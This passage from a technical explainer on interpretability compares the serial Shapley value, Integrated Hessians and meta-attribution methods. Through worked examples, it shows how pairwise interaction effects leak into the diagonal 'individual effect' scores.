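3·x1·x2·x3 + x4 + x5 + x5·x6 + x6·x7·x8

and the off-diagonal scores showed the correct pattern of interactions.

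The diagonal is less reliable, even if the fitted model is perfect. Take a zero baseline and an input where all eight features equal 1. Only x4 and x5 have individual effects, and both effects are 1. The serial Shapley value gives these diagonal scores:

| Feature | Pure individual effect | Diagonal score |
|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 0 each | 0.33 each |
| x4 | 1 | 1 |
| x5 | 1 | 1.25 |
| x6 | 0 | 0.36 |
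| x7, x8 | 0 each | 0.11 each |

Only x4, which takes part in no interaction, has the correct score. A user could rely on this table to identify which features interact, but not which ones act alone. Applying integrated gradients twice gives the same numbers here because every term is a plain product.

The baseline test for methods that stop at pairs does not count contributions from three-feature terms as errors. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) sets a stricter condition called interaction distribution. For a pairwise table, it requires every pure interaction to contribute nothing to single-feature scores, however many features the interaction involves. The serial Shapley value fails this condition for both pairs and larger groups.

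### Applying the method more than twice

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also define versions that apply the Shapley value k times, which gives scores to groups of up to k features. Each application corresponds to another random order. A group receives the interaction when the features that come last in the k orders are exactly its members.

With three applications, the same feature of a pair comes last all three times with probability 2/8, so a quarter of a two-feature interaction goes into the individual scores, compared with half for two applications. In the running example, x1 gets 4.25, x2 gets 2.25 and the pair gets 13.5. Further applications reduce the share that goes into individual scores, but never to zero.

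Interactions among three features show the limits of this approach. The Shapley value must be applied at least three times to give such a group its own score. Even then, the group receives only 22% of its own interaction, because the probability that a different feature comes last in each of the three orders is 6/27. Pairs receive 67%, and single features receive the remaining 11%.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose a modification that assigns the pure effects of all groups of up to k features directly and uses the repeated Shapley value only for larger groups. With k = 2, the modified method gives the correct scores of 2, 0 and 18 in the running example, and it passes the baseline test. But it still adds a third of every three-feature interaction to the scores of single features, so it does not meet Dhamdhere and colleagues' stricter condition.

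### Why completeness does not prevent leakage

*Higher-Order Feature Attribution* describes serial methods with operators, which take one function and return another. Let A_i be the operator that takes a model f and returns the score φ_i as a function of the input. A serial method applies A_i to f and then A_j to the result, which gives A_j A_i f. The paper develops this only for integrated gradients, but the steps below need only linearity and completeness, which the Shapley value also has.

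For a function that is zero at the baseline, completeness means that the scores of all features add up to the function itself. The operators therefore sum to the identity, the operator that changes nothing:

A_1 + A_2 + … + A_d = I

Applying both sides twice gives

Σ_i Σ_j A_j A_i = I

so the entries of the whole table also add up to the function. This equation fixes the total but does not determine how much of it is on the diagonal.

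The paper shows that in an additive model, where no features interact, A_i A_i = A_i and A_j A_i = 0 for different features. Applying A_i a second time therefore changes nothing, and the diagonal is correct. For a pure interaction of two features, A_i returns half of the interaction. A_i A_i then returns a quarter, but it should return zero for the diagonal to be correct.

The paper introduces A_j A_i by analogy with second derivatives, but applying A_1 twice differs from differentiating twice with respect to x1. The derivative of x1·x2 with respect to x1 is x2, which no longer contains x1, so differentiating again gives zero. But A_1 turns x1·x2 into ½·x1·x2, which still depends on x1, so the second application assigns part of it to x1 again.

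Changing how the first application splits the interaction does not reduce the leakage. Suppose a complete and linear method always gives one feature a share w of an interaction and the other feature 1 − w. Applying the method twice puts w² + (1 − w)² of the interaction on the diagonal. This amount reaches its minimum of one half when w is one half, whereas a 90 to 10 split would leave 82% of the interaction there. The Shapley value splits the interaction equally, so it has the least leakage for pairs among serial methods of this kind.

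### When the interaction is negative

In the running example, leakage makes the individual effects look too large. A negative interaction makes them look too small, as the "exclusive or" of two switches shows. Its output is 1 if exactly one switch is on and 0 otherwise. At the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), each switch has a pure individual effect of 1, and the interaction is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2.

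The ordinary Shapley value of each switch is zero, because a switch raises the output by 1 if it arrives first and lowers it by 1 if it arrives second. For the second application, we need the score of x1 on each masked input. The score is 1 when only x1 is present and 0 in the other three cases. If x1 arrives first, it raises its score to 1, and x2 then lowers it to 0. If x2 arrives first, the score stays at 0 throughout. The averages are 0.5 for x1 and −0.5 for x2, and the second row follows by symmetry:

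| | Influence of x1 | Influence of x2 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of x1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Score of x2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

This is more informative than two scores of zero, and all the signs are correct. But the individual effects are half their true size, and so is the interaction, whose two entries sum to −1 instead of −2. A user would underestimate both and could not detect the error from the row sums.

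A stronger negative interaction can also reverse the sign of an individual effect. Suppose each of two features alone raises the output from 0 to 1, but the output is −4 when both are present. The interaction is −6, and a quarter of it goes to each diagonal entry, which becomes 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The table then shows each feature lowering the output by itself, although each one alone raises it. For two features, the sign reverses whenever the interaction has the opposite sign to the individual effect and is more than four times as large.

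### Recovering the pure effects from the table

If a model contains only individual effects and interactions between two features, the leakage is easy to undo. An interaction between i and j adds a quarter of its size to φ_{j→i} and the same amount to φ_{i→i}. Subtracting the off-diagonal entries of a row from its diagonal entry therefore leaves the pure individual effect:

m_i = φ_{i→i} − Σ_{j≠i} φ_{j→i}

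In the running example, this gives 6.5 − 4.5 = 2 for x1 and 4.5 − 4.5 = 0 for x2. In the "exclusive or" example, it gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for each switch. Multiplying an off-diagonal entry by four gives the full interaction, 18 in the first case and −2 in the second.

The correction fails when three features interact. For example, the function x1·x2·x3 outputs 18 at the input (1, 3, 6). With a zero baseline, this output is a pure interaction of all three features, so each of the nine entries in the table is 18/9 = 2. The formula then gives every feature an individual effect of 2 − 2 − 2 = −2, even though no feature changes the output on its own.

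A better formula would not help, because different models can produce the same table. Suppose a second model has an individual effect of −2 for each feature, an interaction of 8 for each pair and no further interaction among the three features. Its output is also 3·(−2) + 3·8 = 18. Each off-diagonal entry is 8/4 = 2, and each diagonal entry is −2 + 2 + 2 = 2. The individual effects really are −2 in this model, but its table is identical to that of x1·x2·x3. Three features have seven pure effects, and a symmetric 3 × 3 table contains at most six different numbers, so some information must be lost.

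Dhamdhere and colleagues found similar trouble when they derived individual effects from the Shapley interaction index, an older score for groups of features that does not satisfy completeness. They used the model

x1 + x2 + x3 + c·x1·x2·x3

in which each feature is either 0 or 1. At the input (1, 1, 1), every individual effect should be 1. The index gives each pair a score of c/2, so the three pairs together receive 1.5 times the actual interaction. Subtracting half of each pair's score from the Shapley values of its two features leaves an individual effect of 1 − c/6. (The paper prints 1 − c/3, but with that value the scores would not sum to the output.) The individual effect therefore appears negative when c is greater than 6. Correcting the serial table with the formula above gives 1 − c/9, which turns negative when c is greater than 9.

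Anyone who can still run the model doesn't need such corrections. Running it once at the baseline and once with each feature alone is enough to find all the pure individual effects, however many features interact.

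## Integrated Hessians, or integrated gradients applied twice

Integrated Hessians are built the same way as the serial Shapley value, but with integrated gradients in place of the Shapley value. Janizek and colleagues designed the method for neural networks, where gradients are fast to compute but the 2^d masked outputs needed for an exact Shapley value are usually too many to compute. The name refers to the Hessian, the table of a function's second derivatives. In the running example, the method puts 10 of the 18 units of interaction on the diagonal, one more than the serial Shapley value does, and gives x2 a larger "individual effect" than x1.

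### Deriving the formula

The first application gives the ordinary integrated-gradients score of feature i:

φ_i(x) = (x_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (b + α·(x − b)) dα

If the model is smooth, this score is also a smooth function of the input, so it has gradients of its own. The second application integrates them along the same line. The influence of feature j on the score of feature i is

φ_{j→i}(x) = (x_j − b_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂φ_i/∂x_j (b + β·(x − b)) dβ

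Suppose that i and j are different features. The factor x_i − b_i does not contain x_j, so only the integral in φ_i changes with x_j. The model sees x_j as b_j + α·(x_j − b_j), so the chain rule adds a factor of α:

∂φ_i/∂x_j (x) = (x_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ α · ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j (b + α·(x − b)) dα

The second application needs this derivative at the point b + β·(x − b), not at x. There the factor x_i − b_i shrinks to β·(x_i − b_i), and a fraction α of the way to that point is a fraction αβ of the way to x. Putting the pieces together gives the double integral for pairs:

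φ_{j→i}(x) = (x_i − b_i)·(x_j − b_j) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j (b + αβ·(x − b)) dα dβ

On the diagonal, the factor x_i − b_i does depend on the feature in question, and the product rule adds a first-order term:

φ_{i→i}(x) = (x_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (b + αβ·(x − b)) dα dβ + (x_i − b_i)² · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f/∂x_i² (b + αβ·(x − b)) dα dβ

In a linear model, all second derivatives are zero, so the first-order term is the whole individual effect. In other models, this term also includes interaction effects, because it uses the slope for feature i at points where the other features also differ from their baseline values. The second-order term has the same problem.

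### The running example

For f(x) = x1 + x1·x2² with a zero baseline, a point on the line to (2, 3) is (2αβ, 3αβ). The mixed second derivative is 2·x2, which equals 6αβ there. The average of α²β² over both variables is 1/3 · 1/3 = 1/9, so each off-diagonal entry is

2 · 3 · 6 · 1/9 = 4.

For x1, the slope is 1 + x2², or 1 + 9α²β², which averages 2. The second derivative with respect to x1 is zero, so the diagonal entry is 2·2 = 4. For x2, the slope is 2·x1·x2, or 12α²β², and the first-order term is 3·12/9 = 4. The second derivative is 2·x1, or 4αβ, and the second-order term is 9·4/9 = 4. The diagonal entry for x2 is therefore 4 + 4 = 8.

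| | Influence of x1 | Influence of x2 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of x1 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Score of x2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |

The rows sum to the integrated-gradients scores and the whole table sums to 20, but the diagonal should contain 2 and 0. The serial Shapley value, with 6.5 and 4.5, at least gave x1 the larger value.

The two off-diagonal entries are equal because the order of differentiation does not matter for smooth functions. Integrated gradients, however, gave the two features unequal amounts of interaction, 6 and 12. The whole difference therefore appears on the diagonal, where x1's entry includes 2 units of leaked interaction and x2's includes 8.

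The correction that worked for the serial Shapley value fails here. Subtracting the off-diagonal entry from the diagonal one gives 4 − 4 = 0 for x1 and 8 − 4 = 4 for x2, although the true effects are 2 and 0. No other formula can do better, because a different model has exactly the same table:

g(x) = (4/3)·x2 + (8/3)·x1·x2

At (2, 3), this model has individual effects of 0 and 4 and an interaction of 16. This kind of ambiguity can arise with only two features under integrated Hessians, whereas it required an interaction among three features under the serial Shapley value.

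### Computing the table for a network

The integral can rarely be computed exactly for a neural network, so Janizek and colleagues replace it with a sum over a grid of values of α and β. They report that fewer than 300 points were generally enough, and about 50 for many problems, though larger models and inputs needed more. A user can check the approximation by comparing the sum of the table with f(x) − f(b).

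This check detects numerical errors. In the running example, a 7 × 7 grid with points at the right-hand end of each interval, as in the paper's formula, gives a table that sums to 29 instead of 20. Using midpoints instead gives 19.8. But the check cannot detect leakage, because the exact table also sums to 20.

Networks built from ReLU units need a further step. They are made of linear pieces joined at kinks, so their second derivatives are zero everywhere except at the kinks, where they do not exist. For example, take a single unit, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), at the input (1, 1) with a zero baseline. Neither feature alone changes the output, and both together raise it to 1, so the output is a pure interaction. The formula gives zero for the pair and about 0.15 for each diagonal entry, which sums to 0.31 instead of 1. The missing 0.69 comes from the kink, which the sample points never hit.

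Janizek and colleagues therefore replace ReLU with a smooth curve when they explain the network, without retraining it:

SoftPlus_β(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^{βz})

This β is a parameter of the curve, unrelated to the variable of integration. The larger it is, the more closely the curve follows ReLU. They rely on a proof by Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) that replacing ReLU with this curve barely changes a trained network's outputs and first-order scores.

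A very sharp curve brings back the original difficulty because its curvature is concentrated in a narrow region that the grid can miss. For a network with one layer, Janizek and colleagues derive a bound on the number of points needed that grows with the square of β. They also tried values of β from 1 to 20 on random networks with 5 and 10 hidden layers, and the error in the sum fell faster with smoother curves. The user has to balance easier calculation against staying close to the original network.

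Smoothing restores completeness but doesn't prevent leakage. As β grows, each diagonal entry in the single unit's table approaches 0.33 and each off-diagonal entry approaches 0.17, so about 65% of the interaction ends up on the diagonal. Baniecki and colleagues also observed leakage in a small transformer they trained to add integers.

### Averaging over several baselines

Janizek and colleagues propose expected Hessians for cases where no single baseline seems natural. This method averages the table over many baselines drawn from the training data. They compared four choices on simulated data with multiplicative interactions: the minimum of every feature, one random point, many random points from the features' ranges, and many points from the training data. Averaging over many points of either kind identified the strongest interactions better than either single baseline, and the training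 data worked best.

Averaging over baselines does not correct the diagonal. For the four equally common rows (0, −1), (0, 3), (2, −1) and (2, 3), functional ANOVA gave individual effects of 6 and 4 and an interaction of 4 at the input (2, 3). Expected Hessians with these rows as baselines give diagonal entries of about 5.9 and 6.6 and only 1.6 for the pair. Three of the baselines differ from the input in at most one feature, and for these the table is correct. The errors all come from the baseline (0, −1), where both features differ. The diagonal entry for x1 is nearly right only because the interaction relative to that baseline has a positive and a negative part, and the amounts that leak from them into the entry almost cancel.

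### The monomial rule

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that integrated Hessians follow a simple rule for monomials, which are products of powers such as x1·x2². We can use this rule to predict the leakage without computing integrals.

Let p_i be the exponent of feature i and p the sum of all the exponents. With a zero baseline, multiplying the gradient by x_i returns the monomial times p_i, and averaging along the line divides it by p. Integrated gradients therefore give feature i the share p_i/p. This share is still the same monomial, only multiplied by a constant, so the second application multiplies it by p_j/p in the same way. The rule for the table is:

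- each diagonal entry φ_{i→i} receives p_i²/p² of the monomial
- each off-diagonal entry φ_{j→i} receives p_i·p_j/p² of it

The exponents in x1·x2² are 1 and 2, which sum to 3, so the diagonal shares are 1/9 and 4/9, and each off-diagonal share is 2/9. Multiplying these shares by 18 gives 2, 8, 4 and 4, and adding the individual effect of 2 to the first entry reproduces the table above. For other baselines, the rule applies to powers of x_i − b_i.

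The rule extends beyond polynomials to analytic functions, which include networks with sigmoid or SoftPlus units. Near any given point, an analytic function equals a sum of monomials (its Taylor series). Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that integrated Hessians are the only method that is linear, follows the monomial rule, and gives scores for these Taylor approximations that converge to the scores for the function itself.

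For two features, the diagonal receives (p1² + p2²)/p² of the interaction. As with any fixed split, this is never less than half, and it equals half only when the two features get equal shares, which here requires equal exponents:

| Interaction | Share on the diagonal | Share left for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| x1·x2 | 50% | 50% |
| x1·x2² | 56% | 44% |
| x1·x2³ | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| x1·x2⁹ | 82% | 18% |
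| x1·x2¹⁰⁰ | 98% | 2% |

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use an interaction like the one in the last row to argue for integrated gradients over the Shapley value. They find it more equitable to give the feature with exponent 100 almost all the credit than to split it equally. Whether or not that is right for a single application, the same sensitivity to exponents worsens the leakage from applying the method twice.

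The lower limit of one half holds for a single monomial, but sums of monomials can give stranger results. The function x1·x2 − x1·x2⁹ equals zero at (1, 1) and also when either feature is masked, so every pure effect is zero. Integrated Hessians still give x1 a diagonal entry of 0.24, x2 one of −0.56 and the pair a total of 0.32. These values sum to zero, as completeness requires. They reflect how the function behaves between the baseline and the input, which cannot be seen from the masked outputs.

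### How leakage changes rankings

If every interaction lost the same share, a user could still compare interactions with one another. Unequal exponents rule this out. Consider

x1·x2 + x3·x4⁹

at an input where all four features equal 1, with a zero baseline. Both interactions have a size of 1, and no feature has an individual effect. Integrated Hessians report the first interaction as 0.5 and the second as 0.18.

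| | Pure effect | Integrated Hessians |
|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 together | 1 | 0.50 |
| x3 and x4 together | 1 | 0.18 |
| x1 alone | 0 | 0.25 |
| x2 alone | 0 | 0.25 |
| x3 alone | 0 | 0.01 |
| x4 alone | 0 | 0.81 |

The largest number is the "individual effect" of x4, which does nothing without x3. Doubling the second interaction would not correct the order, because its value would be 0.36, still less than 0.5. The second interaction must be about 2.8 times as large as the first before it ranks higher. The serial Shapley value also loses half of each interaction, but it gives 0.5 for both and so preserves their order.

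### What the diagonal leaves after subtraction

Janizek and colleagues describe a feature's diagonal entry as its main effect "after interactions with all other features have been subtracted". The arithmetic is correct. For x2 in the running example, 12 − 4 = 8.

But all 12 units in the score of x2 come from the interaction. The method subtracts 4 of them and counts the other 8 as a main effect. In general, if a feature receives a share w of a monomial interaction, subtracting the off-diagonal entries in its row removes only the fraction 1 − w of that share. For x4 in the example above, w is 0.9, so the subtraction removes only a tenth of its share.

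The paper supports its interpretation with a property called self-completeness: if a feature's off-diagonal entries are all zero, its diagonal entry equals its integrated-gradients score. This property covers only features that act alone. The paper also proves other properties. For example, two networks that compute the same function receive the same table, and features that play interchangeable roles receive equal scores. None of these properties limits how much of an interaction the diagonal can contain.

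An appendix to the Integrated Hessians paper discusses Dhamdhere and colleagues' interaction distribution, a condition that keeps interactions out of the scores of smaller groups. The paper criticizes the Shapley-Taylor index, which satisfies this condition, for not connecting the scores of pairs to the ordinary scores of features, and it calls the choice between the two properties subjective. Baniecki and colleagues have since proved that the connection exists. A feature's individual effect plus half the sum of its Shapley-Taylor pair scores equals its Shapley value, so a method can have both properties.

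How much this leakage matters in practice depends on the signs of the diagonal entry and the interactions. Janizek and colleagues give the example of a film review that praises a director for getting realistic performances from a "mainly nonprofessional cast". They conclude that "nonprofessional" has a negative main effect, which its positive interactions with the context outweigh. Leakage probably strengthens this conclusion. Positive interactions push the diagonal entry up, so an entry that is still negative suggests an even more negative individual effect. With the same interactions, a positive diagonal entry would have been much weaker evidence of a positive individual effect, since leaked interaction alone could explain it.

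*Faith-Shap* (2022) contains a less clear case, a film review whose writer was "completely blown away". The pair of "blown" with itself has the third-highest score on the list for integrated Hessians, while three indices based on the Shapley value all rank the pair "blown" and "away" first or second. Leakage would produce this pattern, but the example doesn't prove leakage because "blown" may have some effect by itself. One of the three indices gives "blown" alone a small positive score.

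### What the diagonal can answer

A defender of serial methods can reply that the diagonal serves a different purpose, which is to help explain which inputs produced an attribution. The score of x2 is ⅔·x1·x2², which rises from 0 to 12 as the features move from the baseline to (2, 3), and it would be zero if either feature were zero. Crediting x2 with part of its own score is therefore coherent, and integrated gradients would divide any function of this form in the same way, here giving 4 to x1 and 8 to x2.

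*Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) interprets the scores this way, as the contribution of one feature to the contribution of another. This interpretation is useful to someone who finds a suspiciously high score for x2 and wants to know which input values to check. Both values matter, and a small relative error in x2 matters twice as much as an equal one in x1.

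The defence works only if the user gives up the usual labels. Janizek and colleagues interpret an off-diagonal score both as the effect on the output of combining two features and as an explanation of one feature's importance in terms of another. The second interpretation is sound, but the first fails in the running example, where combining the features adds 18 but the two off-diagonal entries sum to 8.

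Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider it "improbable" that a best method exists, because different sets of reasonable conditions lead to different methods, and they advise choosing by context. Integrated Hessians may therefore still be suitable for explaining attributions, but this does not make the diagonal a valid measure of individual effects. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn count the failed baseline test among the method's weaknesses.

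### The experiments of 2021

Janizek and colleagues first tested speed. They computed all pairwise scores for 1,000 inputs to a five-layer network with 128 units per layer, in versions with 5, 50 and 500 features. At 500 features, estimating the Shapley interaction index from only 200 samples would have taken about 1,000 hours, so they did not complete it. Integrated Hessians finished, and it became faster than several simpler methods as the number of features grew. Its number of passes through the network grows with the square of the number of features rather than exponentially, and graphics processors can run many of them in parallel.

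Quadratic growth is still a problem for images. A 224 × 224 image has more than a billion pairs of pixels. *H-Sets* (2026) describes integrated Hessians as requiring a lot of computation for this reason. It uses second derivatives only to find which pixels interact, and scores the interactions with another method.

The accuracy test adapted a benchmark called Remove and Retrain. In the original version, experimenters delete the features that a method ranks highest, retrain the model and measure how far its performance falls. A better ranking makes performance fall faster. Deleting two features to test their interaction would also delete their individual effects. In the paper's example, the function x1 + x2 + 0.1·x3·x4, deleting x1 and x2 lowers performance the most, although they do not interact.

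They avoided this by simulating data with known interactions. Each input had 10 independent features, and the target was a weighted sum of 20 terms, each involving a different pair of features. To remove an interaction, they multiplied its term in the target by random noise. They then retrained a three-layer network five times and measured the error. They repeated the test with five kinds of term: x_i·x_j, tanh(x_i + x_j), cos(x_i + x_j), and the maximum and minimum of the two features. Integrated Hessians beat the simpler methods on every kind of term and did about as well as the two Shapley-based indices, with much less computation.

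These were good results for finding strong interactions, but such a test would barely reveal leakage because it uses only the order of the pairs and leaves out the diagonal. All 20 terms in a run also have the same form. With plain products and a zero baseline, every pair loses exactly half of its interaction, so the order of the pairs doesn't change. The test also doesn't fully separate individual effects from interactions, because a term such as tanh(x_i + x_j) includes what each feature does alone, and the noise disturbs that part too.

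*How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) provides an even clearer case. One of its test functions has 40 features and contains only single features, squares and plain products. Integrated Hessians separated the interacting pairs from the others perfectly, with the highest possible score of 1.0. Yet suppose that all features equal 1 and the baseline is zero. Each of the first ten features then has an individual effect of 2 and takes part in nine interactions of size 2. A quarter of each interaction leaks into its diagonal entry, which becomes 2 + 9·0.5 = 6.5. A perfect score for ranking pairs is thus compatible with individual effects more than three times too large. (The paper's other three test functions used logical conditions, and it lists no result for integrated Hessians on them.)

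A test with terms of different forms, such as x1·x2 and x3·x4⁹, could have shown the distorted ranking. Comparing each diagonal entry with the change in output when only that feature is present would have shown the leakage directly.

Leakage is less of a problem for some of the paper's applications, which depend only on whether an interaction is positive or negative. One of these models how leukaemia cells from patients respond to pairs of drugs, using 12,362 measurements. The network learned a strong negative interaction between venetoclax and artemisinin, though the size of that interaction is less certain than its sign. External data confirmed that the two drugs work less well together than their separate effects would suggest.

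### Assigning the pure effects first

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn modify integrated Hessians in the same way as the serial Shapley value. Their augmented version assigns the pure effects of single features and pairs directly, and applies integrated Hessians only to the rest of the model. In the running example nothing remains, and the scores are again 2, 0 and 18. The augmented version scores the pair as a unit instead of dividing the 18 between φ_{2→1} and φ_{1→2}.

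The remainder is a function of the input, not a single number, so subtracting a few masked outputs is not enough to find it. Because integrated Hessians are linear, one can instead apply them to the full model and then, for every pair, to the model with all other features masked. The separate calculation for each pair removes much of the speed that made the method attractive.

Part of an interaction among three features still ends up on the diagonal. The function x1·x2·x3⁴ is zero unless all three features are present, so all of it belongs to the remainder. The exponents sum to 6, so the diagonal receives 1/36 + 1/36 + 16/36, or half of the interaction, and most of that half goes to x3. The Sum of Powers method avoids this by distributing interactions among three or more features only to pairs.

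### Applying integrated gradients more than twice

Janizek and colleagues mention applying integrated gradients k times to score larger groups but do not pursue it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn worked out the corresponding monomial rule, and *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* developed the approach into a general theory of repeated attribution in 2025. Its second-order scores have the same formulas as integrated Hessians, so they leak by the same amounts.

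With three applications, each entry has three indices, and its share of a monomial is the product of three fractions p_i/p. For x1·x2², the entries that involve only x1 receive 1/27 of the interaction, and those that involve only x2 receive 8/27. At (2, 3), the individual scores are 2.67 for x1 and 5.33 for x2, and the pair's score is 12. The pair now receives two thirds of its interaction instead of 44%, but x2 still appears to have twice the individual effect of x1.

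Applying integrated gradients more times reduces the leaked share, but only slowly when the exponents are unequal. For x1·x2, it takes five applications to bring the share below 10%. For x3·x4⁹, it takes 22, because each application reduces the part attributed to x4 alone by only a tenth. A table for k applications also has d^k entries, so this remedy is impractical.

Higher orders are also harder to interpret. The entries with indices (1, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 2) both describe the pair x1 and x2. For x1·x2², they receive 2/27 and 4/27 of the interaction, a difference that comes entirely from the exponents. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* acknowledges that the distinction is hard to picture and suggests adding such entries together for display.

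The paper's synthetic test used a known function of eight features. It compared the scores for a fitted model with a "ground truth", which was the same kind of scores computed for the true function. Both sets of scores contained the same leakage, so their agreement shows that the fitted model was close to the true function, but does not show that the scores separate individual effects from interactions.

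The paper also analysed house prices in Taipei with a six-feature model. For three randomly chosen houses, the distance to the nearest metro station, the number of nearby shops and the latitude appeared to act jointly, while other features contributed in isolation. The off-diagonal entries are the right evidence for this grouping, but the diagonal entries can't show how much each of those three features would contribute without the other two.

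## Keeping one feature present while masking the others

The serial Shapley value assigns part of the interaction to the diagonal because, in half of its orders, another feature is added before the target, when the target has no score to influence. Baniecki and colleagues remove those orders by keeping the target at its real value and adding only the other features. They call this calculation the metagame and its scores meta-attributions. In the running example, the meta-attributions on the diagonal are 2 and 0, and the whole interaction is off the diagonal. The procedure works for any attribution method that can run on masked inputs, including integrated gradients and gradient × input.

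### The procedure

Let φ_i(S) be the score of feature i when the features in S are present and all others are at the baseline. These steps fill in row i of the table:

1. Keep feature i present, mask every other feature and compute i's score. This score, φ_i({i}), is the diagonal entry φ_{i→i}.
2. Restore each possible subset of the other features in turn, with i always present, and compute i's score again each time.
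3. Treat the other d − 1 features as players in a game whose payoff is i's score. The Shapley value of player j in this game is the off-diagonal entry φ_{j→i}.

In other words, feature i is there from the start, the others arrive in random order, and φ_{j→i} is the average change in i's score when j arrives. As a formula:

φ_{j→i} = Σ_S [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 2)! / (d − 1)! ] · [ φ_i(S ∪ {i, j}) − φ_i(S ∪ {i}) ]

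The sum runs over every set S that contains neither i nor j.

The procedure combines two methods. The inner method, which the user can choose, produces the scores φ_i(S). The outer method, which is always the Shapley value, divides the changes in those scores among the other features. Baniecki and colleagues name each combination after its inner method: the Meta-Shapley value, Meta-IG for integrated gradients and Meta-G×I for gradient × input. They note that another rule could replace the outer Shapley value if it also divides the full change among the other features. The diagonal would stay the same because it doesn't depend on the outer method.

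With two features, only one player remains, so there is nothing to average. A third feature shows how the averaging works. Take the function

x1 + x1·x2² + x1·x3

at the input (2, 3, 5) with a zero baseline. The new interaction, between x1 and x3, is worth 10. With the Shapley value as the inner method, the score of x1 is 2 when it is alone, 11 with x2 present, 7 with x3 present and 16 with both. Feature x2 adds 9 whether it arrives before or after x3, and x3 adds 5 either way. The row for x1 is therefore 2, 9 and 5. The order of arrival makes a difference only if three or more features interact.

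### The running example with three inner methods

For two features, the whole table follows from four scores, two for each feature. One is its score when the other feature is at the baseline, and the other is its ordinary score:

| Inner method | Score of x1 at (2, 0) | Score of x1 at (2, 3) | Score of x2 at (0, 3) | Score of x2 at (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2 | 11 | 0 | 9 |
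| Integrated gradients | 2 | 8 | 0 | 12 |
| Gradient × input | 2 | 20 | 0 | 36 |

At (2, 0), the function's slope with respect to x1 is 1 + x2² = 1, and it stays 1 along the whole line from the baseline. Both gradient methods therefore give x1 a score of 2·1 = 2. At (0, 3), the slope with respect to x2 is 2·x1·x2 = 0, so x2 scores zero.

The scores with one feature present go on the diagonal. The off-diagonal entries are the differences the other feature makes to those scores. For example, integrated gradients give φ_{2→1} = 8 − 2 = 6 and φ_{1→2} = 12 − 0 = 12. The next table compares the results with those of the serial methods.

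| Method | φ_{1→1} | φ_{2→2} | φ_{2→1} | φ_{1→2} | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial Shapley value | 6.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 20 |
| Meta-Shapley value | 2 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 20 |
| Integrated Hessians | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Meta-IG | 2 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| Meta-G×I | 2 | 0 | 18 | 36 | 56 |

All three meta-attributions have the correct diagonal. The Meta-Shapley value and Meta-IG also assign 18 to the pair, but Meta-G×I assigns 54 because gradient × input already counts the interaction three times in its ordinary scores, and the metagame only breaks those scores down.

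The "exclusive or" of two switches shows that the repair also works for negative interactions. The Shapley score of each switch is 1 when only that switch is on and 0 when both are on. The Meta-Shapley value therefore gives 1 for each diagonal entry and −1 for each off-diagonal entry. The diagonal entries are the full individual effects, and the two off-diagonal entries add up to the full interaction of −2. The serial table contained only half of each.

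### The step that drops out

For the Shapley value, the metagame drops the order in which x2 arrives before x1. The diagonal entry of x1 therefore changes from (2 + 11)/2 to 2, and φ_{2→1} changes from (9 + 0)/2 to 9.

Integrated Hessians have no orders of arrival, but a similar comparison is possible. The integrated-gradients score of x1 is itself a function of the input:

φ_1(x) = x1 + ⅓·x1·x2²

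It rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 8 at the input (2, 3). To divide these 8 units between x1 and x2, one can move from the baseline to the input and credit every change in the score to the feature whose movement causes it. The result depends on the route:

| Route from (0, 0) to (2, 3) | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 4 | 4 |
| x1 moves first, then x2 | 2 | 6 |
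| x2 moves first, then x1 | 8 | 0 |

Integrated Hessians use a straight-line path, along which x1 and x2 change together. Once x2 is no longer zero, each increase in x1 also raises the interaction term, and the method credits that rise to x1. In the metagame, x1 changes only while x2 is zero. The interaction term is therefore zero along that part of the path and adds nothing to the diagonal.

The metagame also needs no second derivatives, so it works on networks of ReLU units without smoothing. For the single unit ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) at the input (1, 1), integrated Hessians left about 65% of the interaction on the diagonal. With Meta-IG, each feature scores 0 alone and 0.5 when both are present, so the diagonal is zero and each off-diagonal entry is 0.5.

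### Why each row sums to the ordinary score

Take any order in which the other d − 1 features arrive. The score of feature i starts at φ_i({i}), when i is alone, and ends at φ_i, its ordinary score with every feature present. The changes on the way must sum to the difference between these two values. This is true of every order, so it is also true of the average over all orders:

Σ_{j≠i} φ_{j→i} = φ_i − φ_i({i})

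Since φ_i({i}) is the diagonal entry, the whole row sums to φ_i.

Baniecki and colleagues call this property hierarchical efficiency. They argue it is desirable for any interaction method because it preserves the original attribution exactly while explaining where it comes from. But the serial Shapley value and integrated Hessians also have this property, so having it does not prevent leakage.

The metagame has a practical advantage over serial methods because its proof does not require the inner method to be complete. Serial methods also use the attribution method for the outer division, so their rows sum correctly only if that method is complete. Gradient × input, for example, is not complete. Applying it once gives x1 the score x1 + x1·x2², which equals 20 at (2, 3). Applying it again to this score assigns 20 to x1 and 36 to x2, which sum to 56 rather than 20. The metagame assigns 2 to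 x1 and 18 to x2.

### When the diagonal equals the model's individual effect

For the Shapley value and integrated gradients, the correct diagonal in the running example is no coincidence. It follows from two properties of these methods:

- They are complete.
- They give a score of zero to every feature at its baseline value.

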